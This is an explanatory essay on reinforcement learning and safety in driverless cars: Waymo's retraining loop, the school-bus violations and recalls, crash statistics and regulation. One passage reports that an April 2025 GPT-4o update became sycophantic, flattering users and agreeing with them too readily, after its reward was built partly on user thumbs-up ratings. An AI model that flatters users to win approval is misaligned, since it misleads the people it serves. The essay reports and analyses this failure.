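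A language model might write a longer list. In Eureka, a system from 2023, GPT-4 wrote reward functions as computer code, a standard algorithm used them to train simulated robots, and GPT-4 revised the code based on the results. This automates the trial and error of tuning rewards. It may also add knowledge, since the model's training text includes many warnings about children running out between parked cars. But the loop can correct only faults that show up in the training results, and if the simulator has no hidden pedestrians, the results won't show that the code ignores them.

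Other systems have a model score what the camera sees during the drive. The agents in *DriveVLM-RL* still did much worse in unfamiliar towns. Yan and colleagues warn that language models that help set safety constraints have only an indirect connection to the physical scene, and may invent constraints or overlook real ones, especially in rare events.

### Has the missing knowledge only moved?

Methods that avoid a complete reward function still mostly require engineers to specify what is unsafe. For example, a car should slow down beside a truck that blocks its view. An engineer using a cost limit has to count fast passes near blocked views as a cost. One using a shield has to include people the sensors cannot see, and one using labels has to find people who will mark a fast pass as unsafe even when nothing happened. Engineers can't leave this to the car, because nothing went wrong in the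 many passes it has experienced.

Moving safety knowledge out of the reward function is still very useful. An engineer can state the rule "Never drive faster than you can stop within the road you can see" in one line, test it on a track and explain it to a regulator. The equivalent penalty depends on how often people step into the road, how much time passing quickly saves and what else the reward contains, and it changes from town to town. Of the three approaches, fixed rules are therefore best suited to hazards that people already understand. Limits and learned costs are better suited to behaviour such as harsh braking, where people disagree about how much is too much and a mistake hurts nobody.

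But a car that keeps learning behind a shield does not learn to be safe. Bouton and colleagues note that their shielded agent never receives the collision penalty and learns only to reach its goal faster. Because it avoids dangerous situations throughout training, its estimates of what would happen in them are unreliable. If the engineers left hidden pedestrians out of the shield's rules, the underlying policy will not have learned to be cautious around them.

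## How are driverless cars taught after deployment today?

Waymo, the Alphabet company whose driverless taxis serve several American cities, uses many of these methods together. A learned policy proposes each manoeuvre, a separate layer checks it, and the cars can send questions to people at a remote centre. The cars drive millions of miles a week with nobody at the wheel, which provides the kind of experience that the argument for unaided learning depends on. But they do not learn from that experience by themselves, because Waymo changes their policy through fleet retraining.

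### From a recorded mistake to a new release

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policy receives rewards and penalties for its actions. A separate network called the Critic helps to judge the driving. The outer loop starts on real streets:

1. The Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving.
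2. Software generates a better way of handling each of those situations, and the results become training data.
3. The retrained policy drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. If Waymo's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, the company sends the new version to the cars.

Both loops run outside the car, so neither changes the policy on board. The car runs a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one that would be too slow for real-time driving.

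The outer loop resembles DAgger, except that software rather than an expert supplies the right action. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of good human drivers, but its cars have now driven much further without a human than with one. The company argues that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace this experience. It agrees with Silver and Sutton on that point.

If a car passes a parked truck at 50 km/h and nobody steps out, the loop can correct the car's behaviour only if the Critic flags the pass as a mistake. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the Critic as a safeguard against a driver "grading its own homework". However, Waymo builds the driving policy, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model doesn't account for blocked views, all three could miss the problem. Waymo also uses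 complaints from riders and residents, which are a more independent check.

A simulator can present hazards before they occur on the road. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes the company on its use of Genie 3, a model trained on a huge and varied set of videos, to create situations that its fleet has never observed. The model could generate any number of scenes with children behind trucks, but only if somebody thinks to request them.

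On the road, the checking layer, which Waymo calls a hard backstop, compares each planned path with physical limits and traffic laws. This shield is partly built with reinforcement learning, so it lacks some of the simplicity that makes a fixed rule easy to verify.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which had learned of the incident from the media. Since Waymo's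 cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

That December, Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and set off again while the stop arm was still out.

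Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles, outside its normal release schedule. By then, it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car received the correction.

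The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by the middle of January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the latest, which happened on 12 January. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

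In February, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that the software release had addressed the situation but was not a total fix, because every encounter with a bus is different (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's software fix for school bus safety violations had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept its total count confidential,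 and that such an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed.

The correction may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in general use for about two months, the period since has been much longer, and more people were watching after the first reports. Austin's count also grew by only about one between mid-January and early March, when The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets. The cars were probably much better by the spring, although Waymo's run without citations includes the summer holidays. The counts are uncertain, since Reuters gave 19 violations for Austin in November.

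### Which premise failed?

The cars passed stopped buses dozens of times without hitting anyone, so they had plenty of survivable mistakes to learn from, and the third premise held well. But somebody still had to recognise those passes as mistakes. Waymo's own monitoring found what the company calls the first known case, while cameras on the buses recorded many others. If a car's driving were scored on collisions and progress, passing the bus would have counted as a success. A penalty for passing a bus with active signals would have helped only if the car could tell that the signals were active, and on 12 January a car had to ask whether they were.

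Waymo's explanation suggests that the fault was in the objective. Keeping out of a bus's way is good behaviour, like holding the centre of the lane, but it became dangerous when it outweighed a more important rule. The correction changed that order of priority. It is unclear from the recall report whether engineers had written the behaviour as a rule or the policy had learned it, so the fault may not have been in a reward function.

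The case is also relevant to the fifth premise, that safe behaviour lasts. A change to how the software predicts other road users broke behaviour that had worked before. This could happen without any network forgetting what it had learned. Retraining a fleet can therefore also break safe behaviour, so a company has to check old skills after every release.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts that Waymo's explanation is complete. He argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, so it can't have stopped and then changed course to clear the way, and a bus with its door open is not about to move anyway. If this is right, the cars had at least one other fault, which the first correction did not fix. Waymo collected data on Austin's buses in December, apparently to help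 its cars recognise their signals. This suggests that the fourth premise failed too, because what the cars had learned about some buses and lights did not carry over well enough to others.

The failure on 12 January was different because the car correctly signalled uncertainty and requested help, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. A person viewing a scene through a car's cameras may be less reliable than the mentor that Plaut and colleagues assume.

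The five premises don't include testing, because an agent that learns unaided has nobody to test it. Waymo's testers missed the fault twice. It was in the August release, and cars kept passing buses after the November correction, which had undergone what the company called successful validation. These failures are the strongest evidence here against relying on a simulator and a safety review alone, though they hardly justify doing without them.

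### Would faster learning have helped?

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, complained that "The Waymos were not learning". About 98% of the people who received a ticket for passing a school bus in the first half of the school year did not receive a second one, while Waymo's cars kept getting tickets. Koopman compares 24 violations by some 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars, with a rate of roughly 1% for human drivers. He concludes that human drivers behave better around buses and are easier to train.

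That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a taxi drives far more than a private car and encounters more buses. But it is also too generous, because it counts each car as a separate driver. The cars all run the same policy, so it is just as reasonable to count them as one driver with 24 tickets.

In-vehicle learning would probably have been even slower than fleet retraining. If each car had learned only from its own tickets, 24 tickets would have corrected at most 24 cars. Fleet retraining corrected more than 3,000 cars within 12 days of the first installation, though it had also spread the fault to the whole fleet. The first ticket came almost six weeks before the correction began to go out, and the slow part was finding the problem and deciding what to do about it.

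A company can make its cars safer immediately, before any policy has learned anything, by restricting when and where they drive. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle. Waymo has since done something similar with other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. A separate NHTSA notice describes how the company restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of driving into closed construction zones on freeways.

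A chatbot update illustrates the risk of making live feedback part of the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company reported that the ratings had probably weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. People rate what they notice and like at the time, so a passenger may well give five stars to a taxi that got them to work early by not waiting for a school bus.

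### How often do driverless cars crash?

The newest figures for a driverless service are Waymo's own. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
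|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row works out to 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count is small, but chance alone cannot explain the gap, since the usual 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 93%, with 7 instead of an expected 93.

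The advantage varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures do not separate rear-end crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

The human figures come from police reports and cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the 32% not reported to the police. It doesn't correct the other two rows this way, so they may understate the advantage. However, the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities have almost no snow.

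The human group also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car can beat that average and still drive worse than an attentive person in some situations. In September, Waymo called the data unequivocal and inferred from the 841 fewer injury crashes that at least 841 people had been spared an injury. This estimate is reasonable, but it depends on the benchmark.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, found a smaller advantage. It covered about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was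 4% higher than for human drivers.

The result is based on 64 driverless crashes. The researchers had to judge from each description whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash, and they decided that only 22% of the industry's 736 crashes met that test. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Even so, an outside team using a different method also found far fewer crashes, and its figure for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's. These findings make it hard to argue that the cars are more dangerous than the average driver where they operate.

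### What the crash figures cannot show

These results are for the whole service. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, follow detailed maps, are never impaired by alcohol, and stay off some roads in bad weather. They also have a checking layer and remote helpers. Any of these could account for a large part of the advantage, and the figures include no comparison between a policy that kept improving and one that stayed frozen. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how much the learning contributed.

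The miles also come from many versions of the software. As Koopman points out, Waymo has since replaced the versions that drove most of the miles it cites as evidence of its safety. The total is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but they assumed a single unchanging system.

To measure the effect of one release, an analyst would have to compare crash rates before and after it. The faulty August release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or about 18 million miles of driving. At Waymo's long-run rate, 0.2 serious crashes would be expected over that distance. Even if the release had tripled the risk of a serious crash, there was a 55% chance that none would occur. About 12 ordinary injury crashes would be expected over the same distance, which is enough to reveal a large change in the crash rate but not a small one.

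The school-bus fault would not have appeared in the figures, because no car hit anyone. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo answered questions about the buses by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, and that its chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman argues instead that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. Cars can fail that standard at a bus stop even if their average over 271 million miles is excellent.

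An accident in January 2026 shows how the two ways of judging can conflict. A Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph before the impact, and Mawakana said that a human driver could not have done as well. That may be true of the last second, but, as with the parked truck, the important decision comes before anybody is visible. If a careful driver would already have been going more slowly, the fast braking does not show that the car did better than that driver would have. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, especially at drop-off and pick-up times, according to Education Week (2026).

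### Rules on changing a car in service

In the United States, a company does not need NHTSA's approval to release new driving software. The agency acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Waymo, for example, had already corrected its cars when it filed the school-bus recall. States can add conditions. Texas rules due to start at the end of May 2026 require operators of driverless cars to obtain authorisation and certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law. A company can certify this for software it has tested, but doing so would be harder if the car might later drive differently.

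The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates, keep records of software versions, and assess before each update whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authorities. These rules work well for fleet retraining, where each update is a distinct event with a version number, but not for a car that adjusts its own network after every trip.

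ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, gives manufacturers guidance on training data, testing and monitoring after deployment. It is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's own biased output becomes the input for its later operation. A driving agent that always hurries past parked trucks, for example, could easily create such a loop, because its new data would consist largely of fast passes that ended well.

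But the clause does not apply to cars directly. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves vehicles that need type approval, the official approval of a model before sale, to the EU's existing vehicle laws. It only requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing new technical rules under those laws. Those requirements include Article 15, so its provision on feedback loops could eventually apply to vehicles through such rules. They do not include Article 43, which lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if its provider specified the changes in advance. A carmaker that wanted to sell a car with in-vehicle learning could not rely on that exemption and would have to satisfy the vehicle authorities.
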